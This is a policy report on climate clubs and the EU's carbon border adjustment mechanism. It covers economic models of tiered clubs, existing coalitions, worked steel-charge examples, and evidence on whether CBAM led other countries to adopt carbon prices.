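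The match rate also gives the first tier a reason to cut more, much as a donor may give more when someone promises to match the gift. If the first tier produces a quarter of the world's emissions, the rest of the world emits three tonnes for every tonne it emits. With a match rate of 43% and similar economies in both tiers, each tonne that the first tier cuts leads to about 1.3 tonnes of cuts elsewhere (0.43 × 3).

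In Iverson's main result, the United States and the EU form the first tier and charge about 60% of the social cost of carbon. The world then makes 32% of the efficient emission cut, compared with 7% if every country acts alone. If the United States and the EU threaten other countries but do not cooperate with each other, the world makes 16% of the cut.

An ordinary club of the same two members reaches only 9%, but this comparison puts the ordinary club at a disadvantage because Iverson assumes that no other country joins it. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, a club founded by the EU and the United States attracts every other country and achieves 45% of the ideal cut. The two models differ too much to compare the percentages directly. Still, the advantage of tiers seems to depend on how many countries an ordinary club would attract.

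Iverson also criticises Nordhaus for not checking whether several different clubs could be stable, and for fixing the target price in advance. A small group of countries, he argues, would have little reason to choose such a high price. Iverson's stability test is less demanding, because it considers only one country switching at a time, but he applies it to every possible first tier. He finds three stable ones, which pair the EU with the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. With small side payments, the pairing with the United States would be better for everyone.

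The match rate is the weakest part of the proposal. Iverson assumes that the highest rate outsiders will accept without retaliating is proportional to the first tier's share of world output, and he concedes that this is ad hoc. If outsiders would retaliate at a lower rate, the club would achieve less.

Iverson's first tier has the heavier obligations, whereas the Diffusion Rule's top tier had the greater privileges. In a stable club of Iverson's kind, no country outside the first tier wants to move up. Tiers can also reflect what countries can afford. Clausing, Aldy and colleagues (2025), in *Global climate cooperation after 2024*, propose a coalition for heavy industry in which the required carbon price would depend on a country's level of development. This scale would ease the problem that one price suits some countries much better than others, and it could still be a published standard.

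### Can people coordinate on joining?

When outsiders retaliate, a country may want to join only if it expects most others to join too. Barrett and Dannenberg use "tipping point" for the number of members at which joining becomes worthwhile. In their experiment, a player could keep 5 or contribute to a common good, and each contribution gave 2 to every player, including the contributor. Contributing therefore left a player 3 worse off, whatever the others did.

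Suppose five countries face this choice and can trade only with those that make the same decision, because members and non-members shut each other out. If each trading partner is worth 1, a country that joins four others gains 4 in trade and pays 3, so joining pays. If only three others are inside, it gains three partners and loses one, and the net gain of 2 does not cover the cost. If each partner is worth 3, it is enough for three others to be inside. If each is worth only 0.5, joining never pays. (The trade values are illustrative.)

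At the two higher values, two outcomes are stable, one with every country in the club and one with none. Nordhaus's search finds stable clubs but doesn't show whether real governments could reach them. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with people in a laboratory, where groups voted on whether to link trade to contributions to the common good. In the unilateral version, a single vote for the link was enough to make everyone play the linked game. In the multilateral version, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point. Some groups had more to gain from trade than others, which lowered their tipping point.

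Groups under the unilateral rule tried linking more often than groups under the multilateral rule, but were less likely to coordinate successfully. Overall, the multilateral groups did better, especially when the gains from trade were low. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), the published version of the study, stresses that the multilateral agreement also committed its members, while players under the unilateral rule decided without commitment. The benefit may therefore have come from the commitment as well as from the threshold.

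A climate club could copy the threshold by delaying its tariffs until enough countries had signed. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, similarly took effect only once a minimum number of countries had joined. It banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

The experiment did not test whether members should be able to refuse applicants. An earlier experiment, in Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, came slightly closer. Players who formed voluntary coalitions, with no trade penalty, did about as poorly as theory predicts. When every player had to join in negotiating a minimum contribution, groups often came close to the best possible outcome. But compulsory participation is a much stronger rule than open membership, and no international body can impose it on governments.

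### Perfect observation and fixed terms

All these climate models assume that members know exactly what carbon price each country charges. Nordhaus also assumes that governments carry out what they negotiate. But a government could tax a steelmaker's carbon and return the money as a subsidy, and other countries might take years to notice. When members fail to notice such evasion, complying does less to improve a country's chance of admission.

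This matters less when the incentive is strong to begin with. In the US example, trade effects of $52.3 billion compare with a cost of $8.2 billion, so joining would be worthwhile if compliance raised the chance of admission by at least about 16 percentage points. At $50 a tonne, the cost would be about four times as high, and with the same trade effects, compliance would have to raise the chance by about 63 points. An ambitious club therefore needs much better monitoring than a modest one.

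Nordhaus also fixes the terms of membership and rules out side payments between countries, because bargaining over shares can go on forever. If three countries have 300 to divide and any two can decide how, an equal split gives each of them 100, but two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them 115 to change sides, and any new split can be undone the same way. A single carbon price leaves less to bargain over. This advantage of a published standard is separate from whether it attracts outsiders, and it matters most when a group controls access. A government that controls access on its own can negotiate different terms with each applicant without fearing that partners will outvote it.

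## How open are the climate clubs that exist?

No existing climate club has both features that made clubs work in the economists' models: a carbon price that every member must charge, and a penalty for countries that stay out. The G7's Climate Club has neither. A coalition of carbon markets launched in Brazil in 2025 asks members to have a carbon price but gives them no trade advantage. CBAM charges outsiders, but only for the carbon in their goods. The closest attempt at a club with penalties was a US–EU plan for steel and aluminium, whose conditions would have excluded China almost regardless of what it did about its emissions.

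### The G7 Climate Club

One paragraph of the G7's *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (12 December 2022) covers who may join, and it says the club is "open to climate-ambitious countries". By taking part, a country indicates that it is committed to carrying out the Paris Agreement in full, reaching net zero emissions by around mid-century, cutting industrial emissions faster and promoting the club's aims elsewhere. The text names nobody to check whether an applicant is committed to these goals, and it left the details of membership to a task force led by Germany.

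The club's terms of reference treat carbon prices and other climate policies as equally acceptable, and it has since moved further from a common standard. In September 2025 it launched voluntary principles on carbon leakage, which Türkiye and the United Kingdom drafted. The principles recognise each jurisdiction's right to set its own climate policies, according to Argus Media's *Climate Club initiative launches 'voluntary principles'* (2025).

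Because the club requires little of applicants, it grew easily. It had 36 members at its launch in December 2023 (Reuters, *Germany’s Scholz announces Climate Club to help developing countries cut industry emission*) and 46 by June 2025. Mexico became the 47th that November. But China and India, which have a large part of the world's heavy industry, were still outside in June 2024, according to Table.Briefings' *Climate club* (2024). Their net zero targets probably don't explain their absence. China's target of 2060 and India's of 2070 are later than the terms of reference envisage, but Indonesia is a member and its target is also 2060.

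Members mostly gain advice and contacts. The German Environment Ministry's *Meeting in Bonn* (2025) describes a "matchmaking" platform that helps developing countries measure industrial emissions, plan cleaner steel and cement production, and find finance. It has supported countries including Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia and Kenya. The terms of reference refer to support for developing countries in general and do not reserve it for members.

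At the UN climate conference in November 2025, the head of the Climate Investment Funds, which lend to developing countries on easy terms, said the first seven partner countries might also receive up to $250 million. Argus Media's *Cop* (2025) names Mexico as one of the seven and reports that Mexico joined the club that same day, so it had presumably qualified for the money before it became a member.

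At the same conference, the club adopted a pledge to expand the market for low-emission steel and cement. The pledge commits members to "voluntary actions", according to the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that the G7 asked to help run the club's secretariat. Germany's environment minister said the pledge could lead to numerical targets by the next conference.

C is therefore close to zero in the formula for complying with an entry condition, and so is B(p1 − p0), since outsiders may receive much of the same help. The club may still be useful, because steelmakers and governments need common definitions of green steel before anyone can set a standard for it, and a forum without penalties may be a good place to agree on them. But the growth in membership is not evidence that countries changed their policies to join.

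### How a country or an importer gets relief from CBAM

CBAM has charged importers for emissions since 1 January 2026. Before that, they only had to report them. The charge applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay by buying certificates, each covering one tonne of emissions. Certificates for goods imported in 2026 go on sale in February 2027. The 2023 regulation that created CBAM offers relief to whole countries and, separately, to individual importers.

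To be exempt, a country must join the EU's emissions trading system or fully link its own system to it, and its producers must pay the carbon price on the goods they export, with no rebates beyond those the EU gives its own producers. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway qualify as participants in the EU system, and Switzerland qualifies through a link. The European Commission can add countries to the exempt list when they meet the conditions and remove them when they no longer do.

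A high carbon price alone does not earn a country an exemption. EU law provides for links only with mandatory trading systems that put an absolute cap on emissions, so a country that taxed carbon at €100 a tonne would not qualify. Importers might owe nothing on its exports after deducting the tax, but they would still have to file declarations, obtain verified emissions data and prove that the producer had paid.

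A link also requires a treaty with the EU. The United Kingdom is probably about as easy a case as the EU will get, because it was in the EU system until the end of 2020 and modelled its own on it. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to work towards a link in which the UK would follow the relevant EU rules as they changed. They had finished negotiating by November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK–EU carbon agreement targets industrial export costs* (2026). They aim to start the link in January 2028, which could spare British manufacturers border charges on about £6.5 billion of exports. Until then, the ordinary charge applies unless the two sides agree on an interim arrangement.

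The importer's route, deducting a carbon price paid abroad, is more open. The producer may have paid a tax, levy or fee, or bought permits under cap-and-trade. Its government doesn't need an agreement with the EU, although the regulation allows such agreements. Rebates and free permits reduce the deduction, because only money actually paid counts.

The EU also decided that only carbon prices can be deducted from the charge, so a steelmaker that spends heavily to meet a pollution standard can deduct none of that cost. This matters to the United States, which has no national carbon price. An American mill can still lower the charge by emitting less and supplying verified data.

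### What CBAM charges for one tonne of steel

The certificate price follows the auction price of EU emission permits. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, and Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026) gives €75.28 for the second. The example below uses €75.

EU steelmakers still receive free permits, so if importers paid for all of a foreign mill's carbon, the mill would bear a cost that its EU competitors do not. The EU therefore exempts some of the mill's emissions from the importer's bill. The exempt amount is a benchmark, based on the emissions of efficient producers, multiplied by a percentage that falls each year. Under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, the percentage is 97.5% in 2026, 90% in 2028, 51.5% in 2030 and zero from 2034.

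Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and the benchmark for that kind of steel is 1.4 tonnes. These are round numbers for illustration, and actual benchmarks depend on the product and how the mill makes it. In 2026 the free amount is 1.4 × 0.975, or 1.365 tonnes. That leaves 0.635 tonnes to pay for, which at €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide is about €48 per tonne of steel.

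If the mill's own government charges €20 for each tonne of carbon, with no rebates, the mill has already paid €40. The importer deducts that and owes about €8. The table repeats the calculation for later years, keeping the certificate price at €75.

| Year | Emissions the importer pays for | Charge with no carbon price abroad | Charge with €20 a tonne paid abroad | Foreign carbon price that removes the charge |
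|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.635 tonnes | €48 | €8 | €24 |
| 2028 | 0.74 tonnes | €56 | €16 | €28 |
| 2030 | 1.279 tonnes | €96 | €56 | €48 |
| 2034 | 2 tonnes | €150 | €110 | €75 |

In 2026 the total carbon cost of the exported tonne is €48 with or without the foreign carbon price. The €20 price only changes who collects the money, with €40 going to the mill's own government and €8 to the EU, instead of all €48 going to the EU. But the government would also charge for steel that the mill sells at home or ships elsewhere, and CBAM does not offset that cost.

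The free allowances keep the charge low at first. If the exporting country has no carbon price, the charge on steel that sells for €650 a tonne (another illustrative figure) rises from about 7% of the sale price in 2026 to about 23% in 2034. For its exporters to owe nothing, a government needs a carbon price of €24 this year and three times that by 2034.

The EU permit price also changes. It fell from an average of about €81 in the last quarter of 2025 to about €78 in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global, which tracks commodity prices. A carbon tax that a parliament sets in advance will usually be somewhat above or below the EU price, and paying more than the EU price earns no refund.

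Generous free permits abroad can leave the importer owing much more. If the mill's government charges €20 a tonne but gives away permits for 90% of emissions, the mill pays only €4 on its 2 tonnes, and the importer still owes about €44. If a mill with no carbon price at home cuts its emissions to 1.5 tonnes, the importer would owe only about €10. At least in these early years, then, some exporters have more to gain from a cleaner factory than from a weak carbon price at home.

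### A steel club designed to keep China out

CBAM does not require the agreement of the EU's trading partners. In October 2021 the United States and the EU set out to create something closer to a true club, the Global Arrangement on Sustainable Steel and Aluminium. It grew out of a trade dispute that began in 2018, when the first Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, including metal from allies, and the EU retaliated. The Biden administration exempted a quota of European metal from the tariffs, the EU suspended its retaliation, and the two sides gave themselves two years to negotiate the arrangement.

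They said any interested country could join if it shared their commitment to reducing trade in high-carbon metal and restoring "market orientation". The second goal referred mainly to China, where state support had helped build far more steel capacity than the country needed. Members would restrict imports from countries that fell short on either goal. President Biden said openly that the arrangement would keep dirty steel from countries like China out of both markets.

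The carbon test already favoured the founders. US mills make about 70% of their steel in electric furnaces, mostly from scrap, while Chinese mills make about 90% of theirs by the much dirtier blast-furnace route. Chinese companies could have responded by building cleaner mills, but the market-orientation test would have required China to change the role of the state in its economy. Even a Chinese mill cleaner than any in Europe could therefore have faced restrictions, although its steel would have incurred little or no charge under CBAM.

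A published standard can thus be selective if those who write it choose conditions that they already meet and a rival cannot. Cutting emissions would have done little to improve China's chance of admission, so the arrangement gave China hardly any reason to cut them. It would have given a stronger incentive to countries with market economies and dirty steel industries.

The second condition was defensible because excess capacity lowers the world price of steel, which makes it harder for any producer to pay for cleaner equipment. A club that ignored excess capacity might also have lost the support of steelworkers and companies whose votes and lobbying it needed. But combining two policy goals in one entry rule weakened the incentive to pursue either, because a country that met one condition could still be kept out for failing the other.

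In late 2022 US officials proposed tariffs on non-members' metal that would rise with the carbon emitted in making it. Members would have had to avoid overproduction and limit the role of state-owned companies. EU negotiators doubted that such tariffs were legal under WTO rules, and they wanted the United States to drop its 2018 tariffs permanently. The two sides missed their October 2023 deadline and extended the truce instead.

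President Trump restored the full tariffs in March 2025 and raised them to 50% in June. In October 2025 the Commission proposed to cut the EU's duty-free steel quotas by almost half and charge 50% on imports above them. Neither measure depends on how much carbon a mill emits, so only the plan's trade protection remains.

### Requests for special terms under CBAM

The United States has also pressed for easier treatment under CBAM. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the Commission noted US concerns about small and medium-sized businesses and promised to work on applying the charge more flexibly. The statement also mentioned an exemption that the EU had already agreed for its own reasons. It covers importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of most CBAM goods a year, whichever country the goods come from.

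India sought relief from CBAM in its negotiations for a free trade agreement with the EU, which concluded in January 2026. The EU agreed to cooperate on recognising Indian carbon prices and the companies that verify emissions. According to the Indian government, it also promised to extend to India any flexibility it gave another country under CBAM. This is less than an exemption, but it could make special deals less attractive to the EU. If the EU excused American steel, it would have to consider doing the same for Indian steel, whose production generally emits far more carbon per tonne.

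The least developed countries have not obtained an exemption from the 2023 regulation either, although Mozambique, for example, depends heavily on aluminium exports to Europe. Fairness is a strong reason to help them, since they have contributed little to climate change and have fewer officials to set up a carbon price or verify emissions. But a blanket exemption would give companies a reason to move dirty production there.

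The EU has a legal reason not to grant exemptions from CBAM as political favours. WTO rules generally require a member to treat similar goods from all other members alike. Russia challenged CBAM at the WTO in May 2025, and such an exemption would make CBAM harder to defend. An exemption for countries with the same carbon price is easier to justify.

On 1 December 2026 the EU's member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to revise CBAM. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) and EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) mention no exemption for the United States, India or any other named country. The concessions to the United States and India thus appear to be promises to cooperate and rules that apply to everyone.

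The deal would make the charge matter more to outsiders by adding 417 products from January 2028, most of them industrial goods made largely of steel or aluminium, and raising the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. EUbusiness lists three tests for adding a product. Carbon must account for at least 5% of its cost, imports must make up at least 10% of the EU market, and its production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. None of the tests depends on where the product comes from, but foreign governments still have no vote on them.

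The deal also provides for temporary exemptions for goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, Reuters reports. The exemptions would be meant to help EU buyers, but presumably every exporter of the product would benefit, including those in countries with no carbon price. In the formula, this raises p0, the chance of receiving the benefit without complying. Occasional exemptions in real emergencies would do little damage, but frequent ones would give exporters a reason to wait for the next exemption instead of investing in cleaner plants. The Council and Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally.

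### The carbon market coalition

In November 2025, Brazil, China and the EU launched the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets at COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil. The coalition brings together the EU, which created CBAM, and two of CBAM's critics. In a compliance carbon market, the law requires companies to pay for their emissions, unlike in a market for voluntary offsets.

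Eleven governments endorsed the founding declaration on 7 November 2025. Marques, writing for the conference's website, lists the three founders together with Armenia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Mexico, the United Kingdom and Zambia. Ten days later, Argus Media's *Cop* (2025) reported seven more, including Guinea, Norway, Rwanda and Singapore. Any interested country could take part at this stage, according to *Countries endorse new multilateral coalition on compliance carbon markets at COP30* by the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum for governments with emissions trading systems.

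The entry rule became stricter when the coalition formally began work in Florence in May 2026. ICAP reports that the terms of reference open membership to countries with nationwide compliance carbon markets, which include carbon taxes as well as emissions trading. Subnational authorities with carbon pricing can only observe, so California could not become a member even though it has its own carbon market.

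This is a published standard, but the condition, as ICAP describes it, includes no minimum price, so a country can meet it by charging €1 a tonne or €75. The coalition also seems to interpret "operate" loosely. Brazil holds the chair for the first two years, although its carbon market will not launch until 2030, according to Eco-Business' *Can the Global South align the world’s carbon markets?* On its website, the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets invites countries "willing to implement" carbon pricing, and that wording fits Brazil better than "operate" does.

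Indonesia and South Korea joined in November 2026, at the next UN climate conference. That brought the coalition to 13 members and 34 observers, according to *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Zhang and Wang, 2026). Eighteen governments had endorsed the declaration a year earlier. Some of those that have not joined may be slow to complete the formalities, but the stricter condition probably also plays a part. Two months before the conference, the World Resources Institute (WRI, 2026), an environmental research organisation that attended as an observer, had called for more developing countries to take part.

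The coalition's members compare experience and work on common methods for measuring emissions and using offsets. The declaration includes exploring ways to make their carbon markets work together "in the long term". Membership brings no relief from CBAM. Chinese steel faces the border charge on the same terms as before, even though China co-chairs the coalition with the European Commission.

Common methods could still make CBAM's open route easier to use. An exporter with a clean factory and a carbon price at home may lose much of the benefit if EU officials do not accept its figures. *International solutions to carbon leakage* (2026), from the British policy forum Wilton Park, recommends common principles for measuring emissions and designing border charges. Agreement would matter more as other countries introduced their own charges, since an exporter might otherwise have to calculate the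 carbon in the same steel several times.

The original proposal for the coalition was more ambitious. The Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration* credits a joint Harvard-MIT research programme with a "catalytic role" in the coalition's creation. Researchers in that programme had proposed minimum carbon prices for heavy industry, set lower for poorer countries, and a common border charge on outsiders. The governments adopted the forum without the prices or the charge.

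To add a minimum carbon price later, members would have to agree on what each country's industry pays after free permits and rebates. GCPP's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026) examines effective carbon costs in heavy industry under eleven existing pricing systems, including those of China and the EU, and under the emerging ones in Brazil and Türkiye. All eleven governments with existing systems had endorsed the coalition's declaration.

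## Has the EU's carbon border charge led other countries to price carbon?

CBAM has probably led some governments to price carbon sooner than they otherwise would have, mainly in richer countries that sell the EU a lot of steel, aluminium or cement. But most of the large countries that have acted since the EU announced the charge in July 2019 already had some kind of plan, and their companies still pay very little for their emissions.

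### Evidence from many countries at once

*Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026) counts 57 carbon pricing policies outside the EU in August 2025, up from 32 in 2019. The number was already growing before 2019, so the count alone doesn't show how much of the increase is due to the border charge.

Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* lists 44 advances in carbon pricing in 37 countries between January 2019 and July 2024, ranging from public discussion to working carbon prices. It also reports that news mentions of carbon pricing and border charges roughly quadrupled in countries that had no carbon price in 2019, with jumps at each major step in the EU's legislation. In the United States, which is less exposed to CBAM, interest rose around the same dates and then fell back.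 The timing suggests that people abroad noticed CBAM, but governments can discuss a carbon price for years without adopting one.

Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy (2026), in *Carbon pricing beyond borders*, come closest to separating CBAM's effect from the general trend. Using data on 163 countries from 2014 to 2025, they estimate how exposure to CBAM, meaning trade with the EU in the affected goods, changed a country's likelihood of adopting a carbon pricing policy. More exposed countries announced significantly more such policies after 2019. Each extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2%. If that means percentage points, a country with five points more exposure would be about 10 points more likely to adopt, a noticeable effect that leaves plenty of room for other causes.

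The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Lower-income countries "have barely responded", according to Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), a commentary on the study.

The main weakness is that countries' exposure to the charge is not random. Countries near the EU tend to sell it more heavy goods, and several of them hope to join it or have already promised to adopt its climate laws. Ukraine, for example, committed to emissions trading in its 2014 association agreement. The European Commission also promotes carbon pricing through diplomacy, as Clingendael's *Why European Industry needs Carbon Diplomacy in the Age of CBAM* (2026) describes. If the EU pressed its closest trading partners harder after 2019, they would appear to be responding to the border charge. Counting policies also gives a carbon price of €1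 the same weight as one of €75.

CBAM's low cost to most countries is a further puzzle. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, put the cost at no more than 1.2% of any trading partner's exports to the EU. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) reports an average fall of about 0.02% in real national spending outside the EU. Costs this small would hardly persuade a reluctant government to tax its heavy industry.

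The charge could still persuade a government that is already willing to price carbon. The cost falls mostly on steel and aluminium producers, who would normally lead the opposition to a carbon price. A government can now tell them that they will pay for their carbon at the EU border anyway, and that a domestic price would keep the money in the country. Resources for the Future compares this to pushing on an open door. The charge will also rise steeply as the EU phases out free permits, so governments may be responding to what they expect it to cost in the 2030s.

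### Which countries should have responded?

Another way to test whether CBAM led countries to price carbon is to work out which of them would gain from doing so and see whether they did. *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2026) summarises a trade model of 43 countries by Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz. In the model, the EU charges $100 a tonne, and each trading partner chooses between paying CBAM and pricing carbon at home.

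| Policy in the model | Cut in global emissions, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| EU carbon price only | 305 |
| EU carbon price with CBAM | 399 |
| The same, with other countries' responses | 691 |

If the model is right, the border charge by itself adds 94 million tonnes to the cut, and the carbon prices that foreign governments adopt in response add another 292 million, about three times as much.

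In the model, only Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan respond to CBAM. China would take part only if the carbon price were below $20 a tonne. That list of four fits the record poorly. South Korea has had emissions trading since 2015, and Canada also priced industrial emissions before the EU announced CBAM. Beaufils names Brazil and Türkiye as countries already responding to CBAM, but neither responds in the model.

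Part of the mismatch may arise because real governments have options between a high carbon price and none. They can start with a low price, give away most of the permits and decide later whether to tighten the system.

### Five countries, before and after CBAM

If CBAM caused a country to price carbon, its government should have made the important decisions after July 2019 and had some reason to care about the EU market. The table compares five countries by the dates of those decisions and by what their exporters can deduct from the charge.

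| Country | Before July 2019 | Main steps since | What exporters can deduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Large plants reported their emissions | Climate law in July 2025, then a pilot carbon market | Very little while permits are free |
| Brazil | A 2009 law provided for a carbon market, but none followed | New carbon market law in December 2024 | Nothing until the market starts, due in 2030 |
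| India | Companies traded certificates for saving energy from 2012 | Law allowing carbon trading in December 2022, scheme in 2023 | The cost of any credits they have to buy |
| China | Regional markets from 2013, with a national one planned | Power stations in 2021; steel, cement and aluminium in 2025 | The cost of permits bought, not of free ones |
| United Kingdom | Part of the EU carbon market from 2005 | Own market in 2021, link to the EU negotiated by 2026 | The cost of permits bought, until the link brings exemption |

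The evidence that CBAM led a country to price carbon is strongest for Türkiye. The government published a Green Deal Action Plan in July 2021, days after the European Commission proposed CBAM, and the plan dealt directly with border carbon charges. Türkiye also sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, so the timing, the stated motive and the trade all suggest that CBAM influenced its policy. Its 2025 climate law allows the government to set up its own border charge. But Türkiye is also a candidate for EU membership and belongs to a customs union with the EU, so it had other reasons to follow EU law.

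Brazil's parliament went fifteen years without setting up the carbon market before it passed the new law, which makes an outside push plausible. But the law's long timetable makes it less likely that relief from CBAM was the main aim, because Brazilian exporters will face the charge for about four years before they have a domestic carbon price to deduct. Brazil was also preparing to host the COP30 climate conference, where a carbon market law would be useful.

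The Indian government presented its 2022 law as a way to meet the promises it made at COP26 in 2021. India and South Africa have both repeatedly condemned CBAM as a unilateral measure, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Official statements are weak evidence of India's motives, because a government that calls a charge illegitimate would not want to admit that it was complying. But India negotiated for the EU to recognise its carbon prices, so lowering the charge on its exports mattered to it, even if it would have set up the scheme anyway.

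India's scheme also shows how a country can have a carbon price while most of its companies pay almost nothing. The government sets each plant a target for emissions per tonne of product, and a plant that misses its target buys credits from plants that beat theirs. For example, a steel mill with a target of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel that emits 2.1 tonnes buys credits for 0.1 tonnes. At an illustrative €10 a credit, it pays €1 per tonne of steel, whereas paying for all its emissions would cost €21. The EU deducts only the €1 from its border charge.

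China offers the weakest evidence that CBAM was the original reason for pricing carbon. Chinese officials listed steel, building materials and non-ferrous metals for the national carbon market in January 2016, more than three years before the EU announced CBAM. They started with power stations and left these industries out until 2025. Resources for the Future noted in 2024 that China was considering adding steel, cement and aluminium before the first CBAM charges in 2026. CBAM may therefore have determined when China added industries it had long planned to include.

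Chinese permits cost about 100 yuan (roughly €13) a tonne in 2024, but steel, cement and aluminium plants received free permits to match their verified emissions for that year. Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026) reports that free permits are not deducted from the EU's border charge.

The United Kingdom was pricing carbon long before CBAM, so the charge cannot have caused it to start. But the charge did influence how close the British carbon market would stay to the EU's, because linking the two brings an exemption. British permits had been much cheaper than EU ones, and their price rose in early 2025 when traders began to expect a link. The prospect of exemption seems to have raised an existing carbon price, an effect that studies counting new policies would miss.

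The United Kingdom also copied the charge. Its version starts in 2027 and will cost importers significantly less than the EU's, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026). Fischer and Mehling say that Australia and Canada are considering border charges too. Each new charge gives exporters elsewhere another market where paying a carbon price at home reduces the border charge, provided that the deductions are similar.

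### Why a weak carbon price is tempting

According to research cited by Fischer and Mehling, the carbon pricing systems being developed in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and Vietnam, together with the expansion of China's system, could cover a further 12.5% of global emissions. CBAM itself covers at most 0.6%. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2025), in *The European Union’s CBAM*, consider the spread of carbon pricing a powerful effect of the charge, even though they found little evidence of the carbon leakage it was meant to prevent. Wider coverage does not guarantee emission cuts, however. Fischer and Mehling say that companies in all five emerging systems pay on average far less per tonne than EU companies do, and in some cases close to nothing.

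Part of the reason is that exports to the EU commonly make up only 1–6% of an industry's output. A steelmaker might, for example, sell 5 of every 100 tonnes to the EU and emit 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. If its government charged €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the steelmaker would pay €4,000 on the 100 tonnes and save €200 in EU border charges. Unless the government returned some of the money to industry in another form, the steelmaker would have good reason to oppose the policy.

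A price on EU exports alone would avoid opposition from the steelmaker, because it would pay the same €200 at home instead of at the border. But it would barely reduce emissions. If mills cut the emissions covered by a carbon price by a tenth, a price on all output would cut the steelmaker's 200 tonnes by 20, while a price on EU exports would cut them by 1. Resources for the Future warns that exporters could avoid even this small cut by selling their dirtier goods in other markets.

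In November 2026, the Commission published detailed rules that ruled out deductions from the border charge for carbon prices applied only to exports. A carbon price counts only if it is binding on producers and covers goods sold at home as well as exports (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The rules list the schemes of Türkiye, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others.

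Free permits reduce the EU's deduction, but a carbon price can still give companies a reason to cut emissions. Suppose permits cost €50 and a mill that emits 2 tonnes per tonne of steel receives 1.9 free. It pays only €5 per tonne of steel, so the EU deducts only €5. Yet the mill gains €50 for each additional tonne of emissions it avoids, because it can buy one permit fewer or sell a spare one. This incentive disappears if the government hands out permits to match whatever the mill emits. Because the EU's deduction is based on what a producer pays on average, it can understate the incentive a foreign system gives companies to cut emissions.

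Fischer and Mehling propose a way to keep the incentive and the revenue. A government would set a high carbon price, give free permits for goods sold at home, and charge exporters for the permits that cover their sales to the EU. In the example, the mill would pay €100 at home on each exported tonne, and its EU customer could deduct the full €100. The Commission's draft rules of May 2026 seemed to allow this, because they disregarded free permits that a producer was entitled to but had not requested. Fischer and Mehling want the Commission to confirm that charging exporters more would not count as discrimination.

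Carbon credits, which companies buy to pay for emission cuts elsewhere, can also weaken a carbon price. Colombia lets companies use them to cover up to half of their carbon tax. At illustrative prices, a company that owes €10 a tonne on 100 tonnes but covers half of those tonnes with €2 credits pays €600 instead of €1,000. Under the draft rules, it could claim only the €600. International credits would count for at most 10% of emissions, and only within a compulsory domestic system. If no such system were required, exporters could buy cheap credits for the few goods they send to the EU, and their governments would have much less reason to price carbon.

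### Sending the cleanest goods to Europe

Exporters can also lower the charge without any new policy or change in production. Suppose a country has two steel mills of equal size, one emitting 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the other 0.5. The dirtier mill has been selling to the EU and the cleaner one at home. If they swap customers, the country's emissions stay the same, but the charge in 2034, when free allowances end, falls from €150 to about €38 per tonne of steel at a certificate price of €75.

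The same thing can happen with electricity. Resources for the Future gives the example of a country that assigns its hydropower to fertiliser plants and uses dirtier energy for everything else. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents member states' governments, lists redirecting cleaner goods to Europe among the practices that could undermine CBAM. Such redirection is hard to prevent because a charge on the carbon in each product will always favour the cleanest products.

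Some evidence suggests that companies have already redirected trade. Aytun, Berg and colleagues compared companies with more and less exposure to CBAM before and after the EU announced it. The more exposed companies reduced their exports to the EU and sold more elsewhere, but they also invested more, particularly in machinery and equipment. The investment could cut emissions if the new machines are cleaner, but selling to different customers would not. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Borders and Global Signals* describes a modelling study in which Paola Rocchi finds that trade shifts away from carbon-intensive countries such as China and India, while emissions fall by only 0.2%.

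### Exposed countries without a carbon price

Mozambique sent over 95% of its aluminium exports to the EU in 2019, so in theory it had one of the strongest incentives of any country to price carbon. A carbon price on aluminium would have let its treasury collect money that would otherwise go to the EU, at little extra cost to the smelter. Resources for the Future used Mozambique as the model case for adopting a carbon price, but a poor country may not have enough officials to run one.

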